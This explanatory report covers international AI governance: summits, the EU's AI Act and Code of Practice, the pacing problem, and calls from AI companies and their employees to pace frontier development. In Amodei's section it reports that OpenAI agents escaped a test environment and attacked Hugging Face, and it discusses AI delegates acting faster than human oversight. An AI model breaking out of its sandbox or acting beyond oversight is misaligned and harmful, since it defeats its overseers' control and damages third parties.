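# Can Democracies Keep Pace with AI? Scientists, Diplomats and Company Leaders in International AI Talks

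## Who takes part in international AI talks, and what they can agree

International AI talks are meetings in which governments discuss common rules, tests or precautions for artificial intelligence, often with companies and scientists present. They range from summits with dozens of delegations to closed talks between two governments. The first in a series of AI summits was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The latest was in New Delhi in February 2026, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027. The United Nations opened its own forum in July 2026. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI.

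Much of the discussion concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and those about to surpass them. A few companies build these systems. The term "super intelligence" (SI) can mislead because it is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, while elsewhere it means AI far beyond human ability.

All these meetings face a timing problem. AI systems improve within months, while laws and treaties usually take years. A democratic government has to win votes, consult the public and answer to courts along the way.

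### What each group brings and lacks

Politicians hold the authority, since only governments can bind a state to a treaty, and often only a head of government can settle a dispute among several ministries. Few politicians have much technical knowledge of AI, and the officials who work for them may not be able to supply it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the American and Chinese bureaucracies, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the officials who can test advanced models are often not the ones with power over them. In the United States, the testing expertise is mainly in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Like the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI is an AI institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models. Its agreements with the leading companies are voluntary, and it cannot stop a release. According to the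 same study, China still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

Diplomats know how to draft a text that governments with different aims can accept, and they keep channels open between meetings. The first US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, lacked that groundwork. Ryan Hass, a former US official, called them "shambolic" in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) because the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Better preparation would have fixed this, but not the staffing problem that Asia Society identifies. It says the channel did not survive the change of administration because generalists from the diplomatic service and the White House ran it without technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

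Scientists bring evidence to the talks but have no mandate, since no electorate chose them and no government has to act on their findings. Some deliberately stay within that limit. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its first report in July 2026, has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence. This choice has a drawback, because the panel's report warns that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

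Companies have the AI systems and know how they trained them, what their internal tests found, and when the next one will be ready. R. David Edelman, another former US official, points out in the Brookings episode that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, came out of the private sector with help from universities, so no state has a monopoly on it. Governments therefore invite companies to the talks. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce joined the leaders of the large industrial democracies for a working lunch on regulation and infrastructure, an invitation that Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented.

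The AI companies that take part in these talks also sell the product under discussion. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the regulated industry, because firms with a great deal at stake have stronger reasons to influence the rules than a dispersed public does. In frontier AI, firms also have much more expertise than their regulators, and Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that such a gap can have the same effect without corruption.

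A multi-stakeholder process includes companies, researchers and civil society alongside governments. The UN's term "intergovernmental", by contrast, generally means that companies and civil society are not invited, as Edelman explains. Who is invited affects the agenda. Participants sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills, infrastructure and institutions for AI. Most other groups put safety first.

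### Declarations, voluntary commitments and treaties

The weakest outcome is a declaration, a joint statement by governments that sets out shared aims but creates no legal duty. Department of Justice Canada notes that a declaration may still have political or moral force, though states do not ratify it. Diplomats negotiate the wording, and governments then adopt it by consensus or by adding their names. A government gives up little by joining, which helps explain why many countries can endorse the same text.

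A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A company or government can adopt one simply by announcing it. A voluntary commitment can still go further than a declaration, because it commits a particular party to a particular action, and outsiders can later check whether that party kept its promise. Many of the companies' promises concern their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which AI capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Governments also rely on voluntary arrangements. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, and it expressly ruled out any compulsory licence.

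A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. Governments have called their treaties conventions, protocols, accords and memoranda, but some documents with similar names are not binding, so a document's title doesn't show whether it is a treaty. A glossary from DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, describes the stages of adopting a treaty. The negotiating states first settle the text by voting on it or signing it. Each state then consents to be bound through a formal act such as ratification, which requires a vote in parliament in many democracies. The treaty creates legal duties only when it enters into force, which can be years after the signing ceremony.

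Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, and it is separate from legal force. A treaty may provide for no inspections, and a company may let outside auditors check whether it is keeping a promise that no court could enforce.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats sort talks into tracks according to who attends. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, gives the usual definitions. Track 1 talks, such as negotiations at the UN or between two foreign ministries, are between officials. Track 1.5 talks mix officials and private experts. From 2004 to 2019, for example, a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy brought serving officials and military officers together with retired ones and think-tank researchers. Track 2 talks are between private experts only. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization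 grew out of Track 2 discussions that later became official negotiations.

There are already many unofficial channels for international talks on AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Ding, 2025) cites the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of discussions between American and Chinese scientists. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, counted 12 Track 2 (unofficial) dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

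Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says participants can explore where two governments' policies might overlap, while the governments can deny any connection with the outcome. Serving officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one question. But private experts cannot commit their governments to anything, and the count of 12 does not show how often officials took up their proposals.

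### The main forums

| Forum | Membership | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments invited by the host, with companies, researchers and civil society | Declarations and voluntary commitments |
| United Nations | 193 member states | Non-binding resolutions, scientific reports, a Global Dialogue |
| G7 | Seven industrial democracies, with the EU taking part | Declarations and voluntary reporting by companies |
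| OECD | Mainly high-income democracies | Non-binding principles |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others may join its AI treaty | Treaty |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Official dialogue and statements by the two leaders |

China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe, so of the forums in the table, it meets Western governments on AI only at the UN, the AI summits and the bilateral talks. It is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish it, a year after China proposed it.

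### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars worried about slow institutions long before the current AI systems existed. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the pacing problem as a situation in which technology "outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) explains that some problems then fall under rules that no longer fit them, while others escape meaningful oversight altogether. Marchant thinks legal institutions are, if anything, getting slower. Some of the delay has a purpose, though, since courts follow precedent so that people can predict the law, and agencies collect evidence so that their rules survive a legal challenge.

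The Collingridge dilemma is named after the British scholar David Collingridge, who stated it in 1980. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are still unknown, but hard to change by the time they are known. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes Collingridge as writing that by then "control has become costly and slow". The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes hard to change because, as it spreads, firms and users come to depend on it and resist restrictions.

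The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma call for different remedies. A parliament that could legislate overnight would solve the pacing problem, but it would still face the Collingridge dilemma because it would not know what to put in the law in a technology's early years.

Leaded petrol shows how long the wait for control can last. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts warned of the likely damage to health at an American hearing in 1925, when the fuel was new to the market. Phase-outs began only in the 1970s, about half a century later, and Europe's ran from 1998 to 2005. The case is in one way worse than Collingridge's formula allows, because the warnings came early and ignorance was not the main obstacle.

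Neither idea implies that control must fail. Collingridge himself recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies whose faults people can still correct. *Social Control of Technological Risks* goes further and argues that industrial democracies have managed many environmental and safety risks well. Regulation caught up with car pollution, for example, although millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. But the article counts late control as a success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also finds risks hardest to manage when they come from diffuse and weakly defined capabilities, a description that closely fits general-purpose AI. Whether AI meets the article's condition for successful late control is a large part of the present dispute.

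### How researchers measure the pace of AI

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an American research organisation, introduced it in 2025. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. They fit a curve relating the model's success rate to task length and find the length at which the rate is 50%. A time horizon of two hours refers to work that takes a person two hours, though the model may finish it in minutes. The measure matters most for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.

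The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. If the horizon today is *H* and the doubling time is *d* months, then after *t* months the horizon will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*), provided the trend holds. The UN panel's report puts the doubling time for agents' software tasks at roughly four to seven months. In the ten months between the UN Global Dialogue's July 2026 meeting and its next one in May 2027, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 2.7 hours at the slower rate and 5.7 hours at the faster one. Over two years, it would reach about 11 and 64 hours respectively. These estimates cover only software tasks, and a system that fails half the time is of limited use without supervision.

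### Four views of what should follow

Carvão and colleagues observe that the debate quickly divides between people who want to remove all barriers to AI development and people who put safety first. Views on international talks are more varied, and four stand out.

- Democratic institutions can adapt in time, perhaps with help from AI itself, which George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, think could improve representation, citizen participation and public services even though policy has struggled to keep pace.
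- Institutions cannot keep up with systems that improve this fast, so AI development must slow down until they have caught up.
- International rules would do more harm than good, because they could fix early mistakes in law, protect established firms and hold back useful technology.
- Smaller states and the public must have a say, because a few governments and companies are otherwise making decisions whose effects reach everyone.

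Some of this disagreement is about values, specifically how much risk to accept and who should decide. Much of it depends on questions that evidence can help answer. How fast can legislatures and treaty negotiators act when they have to? Do companies and governments keep promises that nobody can enforce? Do governments change course when scientists from many countries agree on a finding? Can rivals such as the United States and China reach an agreement that lets each check the other's compliance?

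## The view that democratic institutions can adapt in time

People who think democracies can keep up with AI usually argue that only the technical detail of regulation has to change as fast as the technology, so AI doesn't have to slow down. A law that named one particular safety test would go out of date as soon as researchers found a better one. A law that tells developers to find and reduce serious risks before they sell a model would last much longer, because the public's reasons for wanting it hardly change. Supporters of this view therefore think parliaments should take the time to debate and consult on the aims, and leave the technical detail to documents that a regulator can revise in months.

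*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) quotes an expert who thinks people often misunderstand regulation, which "sets out societal values and expectations that new technologies need to align to". Courts have long applied old duties to new things. British judges set out a manufacturer's duty to take reasonable care in a 1932 case about a bottle of ginger beer, and that duty now covers products that did not exist then.

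### Framework laws and delegated rules

A framework law sets general duties and gives a public body the power to fill in the details. The EU's AI Act is the main example for frontier AI. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change certain parts of the law through delegated acts. The European Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act, but they don't have to negotiate a new law each time.

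The Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to those with "systemic risk". Developers have to evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The legal definition covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so it can cover new models as capabilities advance without being amended. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

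The training threshold is likely to become outdated sooner than the definition. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, points out that developers now make large gains after the main training run, and by letting models compute for longer before they answer. A rule based only on the scale of training will miss some of these gains. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, the sort of repair that defenders of framework laws have in mind.

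### The EU's Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain in detail how a developer should assess a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to provide that detail, and companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

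The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code. According to the Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part. The experts held three rounds of consultation and received over 1,600 written submissions. The process began in July 2024, and the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The chairs for the safety chapter were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio (who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel) and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

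Two of the three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. They cover matters such as technical documentation and respect for websites that refuse automated copying. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set it out, a company that signs this chapter goes through the following steps:

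1. It writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers, describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.
2. It runs quick tests during development at points it has fixed in advance, for example after a certain amount of computing.
3. Before release, it identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
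4. It reports all this to the AI Office and keeps monitoring the model after release.

A company must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of adopting it. It has two days to report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

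The AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years, and the European Commission accepts that even a text written to last will need periodic updates. A proposal on artificialintelligenceact.eu would keep a regular cycle so companies can plan, but add emergency updates that take effect immediately in very rare cases.

Most of the adjustment so far has come through interpretation of the Code, which required no change to its wording. The companies that signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office explained that data on how people actually use a model can feed into the assessment of its risks, as Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports. It also limited "marginal risk" clauses, under which a company accepts a risk because comparable models already pose it, to exceptional circumstances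 with strict evidence. In October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of who inside a company must answer for systemic risk, with a checklist.

Some 26 companies signed the code at first, according to Kroet (2025). A September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. The EU's AI Act still applies to these companies if they offer models in the EU, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

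The Code is thus a voluntary commitment backed by a binding law. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission could impose those fines from August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). That is quick for a new regulator, though a request for information is only the first stage of enforcement.

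The EU has since used the same method for labelling AI-generated content. Experts and officials published a second code in June 2026, and the Commission judged it adequate within a month, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*.

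### Review dates, expiry clauses and standing monitoring

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. Under an expiry clause, or sunset clause, the rule lapses unless the legislature renews it. Expiry clauses suit the early years of a technology, when lawmakers have to guess, because a bad rule lapses without a campaign to repeal it. But they are risky for safety rules. A company that dislikes a safeguard would only have to delay the renewal vote, and a parliament busy with something else might let a good rule lapse.

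A review is of little use if nobody has been following the technology in the meantime. Xavier proposes that ministries, courts, regulators and other large public bodies permanently monitor what AI systems can do. Their staff would track how long the systems can work on their own, what tools they can use and how reliable they are in the institution's field. Each institution would also sort its uses of AI by type of risk, sensitivity of the sector and whether a mistake can be undone.

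The most useful part of Xavier's framework is a set of "if-then" triggers that officials agree on before an emergency. A benefits agency might decide, for example, that if a model starts to fail in a certain way, staff will check every decision it drafts until the fault is gone. Xavier wants the arrangements to work whether AI progress slows, continues or speeds up, and he recommends a review every three or six months.

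Xavier presents this as a synthesis of existing research and does not report testing it in any institution. The triggers also depend on good measurements, which are hard to get. He notes that leading models do well on some difficult tasks but still fail at apparently simpler ones, such as counting.

How often these reviews happen matters a great deal at the current pace of AI progress. The UN panel's doubling times of four to seven months for AI agents' software tasks give a rough idea of how much can change between reviews.

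| Review | Longest interval | Growth in time horizon over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the EU Code | 2 years | 11 to 64 times |
| A company's safety framework under the Code | 1 year | 3 to 8 times |
| A public body's controls in Xavier's proposal | 6 months | 1.8 to 2.8 times |

These are maximum intervals, and a serious incident should prompt a company to reassess sooner. But the AI Office may leave the text alone for two years, so the adaptive approach also depends on the companies' own frameworks and the AI Office's guidance, which can change faster.

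### What European experts expect

Ojanen and his colleagues at the think tank Demos Helsinki put these questions to European specialists in a Policy Delphi. In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel over several rounds, usually to find a consensus, but a Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements and policy options. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve of them took part in both, so the panel had 29 experts in all, mainly from universities, think tanks, the European Commission and the European Parliament.

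In the first round, the panel rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, on scales from one to five.

| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving regulatory gaps | 81% | 0% |
| Treaties or global bodies will provide robust AI governance by the end of the decade | 28% | 86% |
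| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable models in the next few years | 9% | 48% |
| EU regulation will hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere | 19% | 5% |

The first row counts against the view that institutions will adapt in time, since four-fifths of a panel sympathetic to regulation expected governments to fall behind. The experts also expected much less from global institutions than they wanted. Few expected governments to restrict models severely, so the panel gave little support to the idea that a slowdown would make up for the shortfall.

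In the second round, respondents rated ways to keep the AI Act up to date. Enforcement staff and money ranked highest, with 84% calling them important, and 78% said the same of updates through delegated and implementing acts. Only 61% thought it important for the law to define AI in technology-neutral terms. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision before they fully comply, scored lowest. These answers support the case for revisable rules, but they suggest that drafting matters less than having the staff and money to enforce the rules.

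The panel disagreed with the EU's approach on one point. Eighty per cent opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. The panellists answered a year before the Code of Practice appeared, so they had not seen how it would work alongside the Act. The panel was also small and unbalanced. Each respondent accounts for between four and six percentage points, and only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

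### AI delegates that negotiate for citizens

All the instruments so far depend on people reading reports and holding meetings. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that this will be too slow once companies and governments act through AI systems. (Joe Edelman, the first author, is not the R. David Edelman from the Brookings talks.) They imagine a company's AI system obtaining permits for a building project that displaces many people before they can respond through democratic means. They propose AI representatives for the public that can negotiate conditions with the company's system in real time.

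The representatives would need to know what people value, and opinion polls are too crude for that. Edelman and colleagues point to an experiment by Oliver Klingefjord and others that used a language model to interview Americans about how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interview questions were about what people would pay attention to in choosing their words, so their answers went beyond a stance for or against abortion. Some who began by quoting the Bible ended up caring whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience.

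The participants then judged whether moving from one such value to another would make a person wiser in that situation. Their judgments formed a map, and an algorithm used it to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value had not won. Under the proposal, developers would train AI delegates on such maps. The delegates would work out what the public would want in a new case and record their reasons so others could check them.

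The obvious objection is that nobody could hold such a delegate to account. Voters can question a representative and replace them at the next election, but an AI delegate might commit thousands of people to an agreement within minutes, and they could examine its reasons only afterwards. Edelman and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, in which an AI regulator guesses what the public would approve, for the same lack of accountability. They say it is an open question how their own delegates could stay legitimate when acting too fast for human oversight.

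That question may have no good answer. Requiring a person to approve each agreement slows the process to human speed and removes the delegate's main advantage. Without that approval, the public is relying on whoever built and trained the delegate. The 89% figure doesn't settle this either, because people who find a method fair for choosing a chatbot's tone have not agreed to its use in bargaining over their homes.

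More modest uses of AI leave the decision with people. vTaiwan, a public forum on new laws in Taiwan, uses a platform called Pol.is. Participants vote on each other's short statements, and software groups the answers to show where opposing camps agree. Krasodomski (2023) writes in *From risk to revolution* that these discussions led to legislation on Uber and on sharing intimate images without consent. Elected politicians still passed the laws. Using Pol.is this way makes consultation better and perhaps quicker, but few other democracies have adopted it.

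### Who gains power when rules become flexible

Flexible rules move decisions away from the legislature. Parliament can block a delegated act, but it had no vote on the Code of Practice. Experts chosen by the AI Office wrote the text, and the Commission and the member states judged whether it was adequate. In *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Andrews reports that members of the European Parliament complained that nobody had consulted them on the final draft, although most AI providers had reportedly received it.

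The Commission answers that the Code creates no new obligations, which is legally correct. But in practice, a company that does not sign has to make its own case that it complies, and a signatory has to follow the AI Office's latest interpretation of the text. The AI Office explains these interpretations in a taskforce of the companies it supervises. This could let officials tighten the rules without a vote, or let companies persuade officials to weaken them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening.

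The second weakness is a lack of expertise. A fixed rule is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether a company followed it. The Code requires a company's measures to be "state-of-the-art", so someone in the AI Office has to know what the state of the art is. Krasodomski argues that governments let their technical capacity run down over decades and now buy in technology because their budget cycles are too slow for it. He cites a count of major AI advances in 2022, in which 32 came from industry, three from universities and none from governments.

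Leaving the details until later also doesn't guarantee that they will arrive. The AI Act relied on technical standards to spell out its duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and law enforcement. The standards weren't ready in time, so in July 2026 the EU postponed those duties by 16 months, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. Ojanen and colleagues worry that the political will to enforce digital law in general is fading. They point to weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law, whose technology-neutral language already left little need for better drafting.

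Britain has gone further with flexibility, and its experience shows that a preference for light and adaptable rules can also become a reason to have none. Successive governments asked existing regulators to oversee uses of AI but did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill that gap but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) described the policy.

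### The defenders' reply

Defenders can reply that parliaments have never written much technical detail. Legislators don't set the dose of a medicine or the thickness of an aircraft's skin. If experts had not written the Code, each company would probably have written its own safety framework and been free to change it. Under the Code, a company still writes its own framework, but it must justify its criteria, log every change and let a public authority read all of it.

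The legislature also keeps final authority. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the Act, and lawmakers can rewrite the Act when they dislike the results. The July 2026 amendment shows that they can do so fairly quickly. It postponed the high-risk duties but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. It also gave the AI Office powers over certain AI systems built on such models, including inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

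A state can hire expertise. Krasodomski gives the example of Togo, which built a digital payment scheme for a quarter of its population in ten days during the pandemic. Ritchie and colleagues want Britain to set up a regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. Markus Anderljung, one of the three, also helped to draft the EU Code. The complaint about the Code's final draft could easily be remedied by sending the text to Parliament at the same time as the companies.

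This reply is stronger on the choice between flexible and rigid rules than on whether institutions can adapt in time. Recruiting specialists takes years, and the AI Office has to compete for them with the companies it supervises. The Code also involves some delay, because a company that has signed its safety chapter may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, and must otherwise stop and add safeguards. The company makes that judgment first, using criteria it wrote itself, and the AI Office then has to decide whether to believe it.

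## The view that AI development must slow down for institutions to catch up

People who want to slow AI development doubt that better-designed institutions would be enough. Flexible rules save time on technical detail, but AI has not made elections, consultations or court cases much faster. If AI progress is speeding up, institutions could improve a great deal and still fall further behind.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared political institutions to Treebeard in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Treebeard is the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Amodei wrote that in four years, AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

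AI could also help governments work faster, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* why the help may be uneven. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of their AI systems. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine, one patient at a time. Society therefore has the most trouble keeping up where protection depends on physical work.

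### AI systems that help build their successors

Chan and colleagues are 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

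As AI systems get better at research, a company in effect gains a larger and faster research staff. That staff builds better AI systems, which enlarge the staff again. The main thing slowing this loop is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists compare the two effects with a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Progress then fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* equals 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

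Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The EU's AI Office, which may leave the text of its Code of Practice unchanged for two years, would face 20 years' worth of progress between reviews.

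That calculation rests on limited data and a simplified model, and it applies only after AI has taken over all the research. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if they need proportionally more of it as models grow, the available data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion. Training time could also be an obstacle, since a frontier model can take three months or more to train. Nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains are still below the level that would set off an explosion but are probably approaching it.

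In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It also found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Even so, a regulator that reviews its rules as often as it did in 2025 now has about twice as much change at Anthropic to deal with at each review.

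Chan and colleagues ask governments to prepare to slow AI down, not to do so at once. They want companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, since outsiders could otherwise miss the start of an explosion. They also want governments to write emergency plans and develop ways to limit the pace, such as procedures for pausing particular work in a data centre. All this has to happen in advance because normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun.

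### The employees' letter

Employees of frontier AI companies had already made a similar request in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter they published on 28 July 2026. They asked Washington to back international work on the technical methods and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

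The letter had 1,171 signatories soon after publication and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and employees of Google and Nvidia. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, also signed and added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

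OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said cautiously that AI progress might become so fast "at some point in the future" that the world would have to pace it, Reuters reports in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it", according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

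Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for the means to slow AI later and took no position on slowing it now, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. The number of signatures therefore shows strong support among AI developers for having those means, but it shows much less about how many would use them.

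### Amodei's plan and the extra year or two

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His reasons were AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI and an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He presents this as a personal worry and gives no calculation for it.

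He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside experts the sort of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
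3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would use the time to make models behave as intended, study what happens inside them, test them for longer and make fewer mistakes in their own operations. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time, unlike current ones, were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

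Most of this work would take place inside companies. Amodei says the public needs time to deliberate on how society uses AI, but he gives legislatures no particular task for the extra year or two. His first essay is thus mainly a plan for safety research to catch up with AI, and it helps democratic institutions only if they use that time to catch up too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the idea, but President Trump rejected it. Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would help prevent misuse by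 customers but would not address Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Pacing and stopping

Some campaigners want a full halt. PauseAI, an activist group, calls for a treaty to stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers can build them safely and democracies can control them. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in favour of a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Under a pacing policy, companies would instead go on training more capable models but take longer over each one.

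In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds this answer incomplete. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. In that case, Amodei's point about authoritarian states would no longer apply, and his case against a halt would depend on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain where that confidence comes from.

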